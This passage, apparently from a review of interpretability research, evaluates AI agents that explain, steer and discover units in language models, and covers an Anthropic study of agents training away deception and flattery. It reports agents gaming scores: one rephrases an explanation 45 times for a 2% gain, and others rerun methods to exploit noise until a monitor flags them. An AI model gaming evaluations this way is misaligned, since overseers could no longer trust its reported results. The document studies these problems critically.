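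The reference latents also had an advantage on selectivity, because the researchers had used the 20 scoring texts when choosing them. GPT-5.6 Sol found a case those texts didn't cover, an English description of the Portuguese language. The reference latent for Portuguese fired more strongly on it than on any of the eight Portuguese scoring texts, while Sol's latent didn't fire at all. Adding this text to the 12 controls would lower the reference latent's selectivity from 100 to about 85 and leave Sol's at 100. This single text isn't a fair sample, because Sol was looking for weaknesses, but it shows how much a perfect score depends on the choice of controls.

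Claude Opus 4.8 found another latent that made the model write in Portuguese, with a steering score of 84.38. So even with a fixed dictionary, at least three latents steer well for this concept. Tan and colleagues suggest using several reference latents in future.

A latent can also get a high steering score while breaking many of the model's outputs. On the task about property listings, the reference latent scored 39, and two alternatives that agents chose scored 90 and 94. But the judge marked 32.5% of the outputs from the first alternative as broken or severely repetitive, and 52.5% of those from the second. The benchmark records broken outputs separately and does not subtract them from the steering score, so an agent that optimised only that score would choose the second alternative.

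### Explanations written to please a scorer

An agent can also start from a given latent and try to explain it. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent for this in 2026 and compared it with Delphi, a widely used tool that explains each latent in one pass. Their agent could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its explanation after seeing the score. Human experts explained the same 27 latents from Gemma 2 2B using similar tools.

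The detection test is the usual explanation score, applied to sentences, and the fuzzing test applies it to words. The average in the table includes a third test, on which all three did about equally well:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

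The experts had the best score on only one latent. For another, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts had noticed that the latent also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but their fuller explanation scored 59%. For a third latent, the experts described its effect on the next word instead of the texts that activate it. Their explanation scored 55%, and Delphi's scored 85.5%.

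Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because many latents have no clean description. The experts' low scores are weak evidence for that, because the experts may simply have written worse explanations, or they may have written better ones and been scored on how easily a language model could apply them. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent, so unless its gain was noise, neither had reached a ceiling.

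The experiment is better evidence that the score penalises some things that make an explanation good. But Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria they used when they considered the human explanations better, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the judging. A stronger judge might handle qualifications in an explanation better.

On one latent, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times, without running any more experiments, to gain 2% on the score. It rarely used steering, which could have shown how a latent affects the output, because that did not count towards the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

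#### A better score, or more attempts?

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its agent starts with a one-pass explanation and revises it up to four times, testing each version on new sentences. A revised version ranked first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model that wrote the explanations.

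But the same seven measures guided the agent's revisions and determined the winner, and the original was compared with up to four revised versions. If all five versions were equally good, a revised one would still win 80% of the time by chance. The win rates therefore don't show that revision helps. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final version, using measures the agent hadn't seen.

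Individual cases are more convincing. One latent responds to informal French, which all four revised explanations included, while the original described expressions of knowledge about technology. For another latent, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored about equally well. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret this as a sign that the latent has several meanings, and their agent reports both explanations. Both could also be poor descriptions of a single pattern that nobody has recognised.

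### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

Researchers can also compare an agent's conclusions with those of a published study, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did for circuits. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 experimented on each component and described its role, and GPT-5 matched that description to one from the published study. The agent did about as well as a version of Claude that saw a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

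Some of the published descriptions are doubtful. One paper described an attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper, as would one that gave a valid description at a different level of detail.

An agent can also match a paper's findings from memory or by guessing. When asked directly, Claude could recite the published circuit for the "Mary and John" task, including where its attention heads are. For some other tasks, it could guess much of the answer. One task had only two published roles, so a random guess would be right half the time.

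To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the "Mary and John" task fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude could not have relied on memory alone. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, which may have been because Claude remembered the answer or because it recovered the pattern from the noisy results.

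#### Swapping the components

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it passes on. They used the average change in the predictions as a measure of the distance between the two heads.

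A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the other heads in its own group and $b$ to those in the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when the groups are clearly separate and negative when a head fits better in another group. On five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, while the published ones scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, although its best run on one task scored 0.30, above the published grouping's 0.16.

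This check suits a problem with several acceptable answers, because any grouping of interchangeable heads can pass. But it tests only the grouping. If an agent correctly grouped the heads that copy a name but described them as suppressing it, its score would not change. Two heads might also do the same job but take input in different forms, so swapping them would disrupt the model. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

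### A target that researchers can measure

Agents have done better at changing a model's behaviour than at explaining it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and received a score.

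The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

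The researchers needed to know whether the benchmarks measured deception, so they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and also tested the chosen methods with an automated auditor that generates new situations. They didn't need to know which training method was the right one, because any method that made a model less deceptive would do.

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. This is good evidence that using several different tests makes a score harder to exploit.

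The comparison with people is less clear. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' figure comes from their best methods, and the best of these was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are.

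Some agents deliberately exploited that noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

The search also benefited from a weak test of side effects. The researchers rejected a method if the model became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the test was too small for these drops to count as significant. The results therefore rule out only a collapse in capabilities, although Anthropic describes the methods as not degrading capabilities.

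Interpretability researchers could borrow the hidden tests and the variety of benchmarks, but they would still lack a count of errors to reduce. No benchmark can yet count the parts that a dictionary gets wrong, the way a deception benchmark can count a model's lies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Could agents find a better kind of unit?

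Most of these agents work with units that people have already chosen, such as latents and attention heads. An agent could propose a different kind of unit, such as a circle for hue or a group of directions that always act together, but agents don't seem to do this often unless asked. In the Anthropic study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. When the researchers required novelty, the winning methods became more original, but in the automated audits the new method did much better on one behaviour and worse on another.

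Agents can adapt unfamiliar ideas when they have a trustworthy score. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude running overnight to improve SAEs on artificial data with known features. Claude raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed features and false alarms, from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human help, Claude reached 0.97, matching classifiers trained to detect the features directly. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that Claude found and turned into an encoder. In the comments, the researcher suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one artificial model and plans to test on a more varied set.

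More variety would help with that, but it wouldn't show whether language models use a different kind of unit. The designers built the artificial data by adding up directions, so an agent that proposed circles would lose even if a language model represents hue as a circle. The designers could reward the right proposal only if they had already thought of circles and included them in the data.

The usual scores don't determine which units to choose on a real model either. A unit made of three directions can reconstruct more than a single latent can, so counting active units favours larger ones. An agent free to define units could make one unit span the whole activation space and reconstruct everything with it. A penalty for each direction would prevent this, but someone would have to choose its size, and a different size could favour a different unit.

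Predictions that the agent didn't optimise for are a more promising signal, because rival units, like rival explanations, can lead to different predictions about new cases. Suppose one agent claims that a model represents hue as a circle and another claims that it has separate latents for red, green and blue. Once both agents have fixed their units, a researcher could move the activations to a point on the circle between red and green and compare each agent's prediction with the model's output. A circle that predicted outputs well would be better supported than one that only reconstructed activations.

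A second signal is whether the new units help with some other task. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from a related problem, in which agents design tools that help other agents interpret data. Language models graded how interpretable the results were, and scores on tests held back from the search correlated strongly with performance on later tasks. The paper describes the score as imperfect and calls for tests that can withstand more sophisticated agents.

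For neural networks, this signal is still weak. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside models give no clear gains to interpretability agents, which can also work from a model's behaviour alone. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If agents do about as well without any internal units, their results give researchers little basis for choosing between kinds of unit. Tasks that agents can't solve from behaviour alone would be more informative, provided someone can check the answers.
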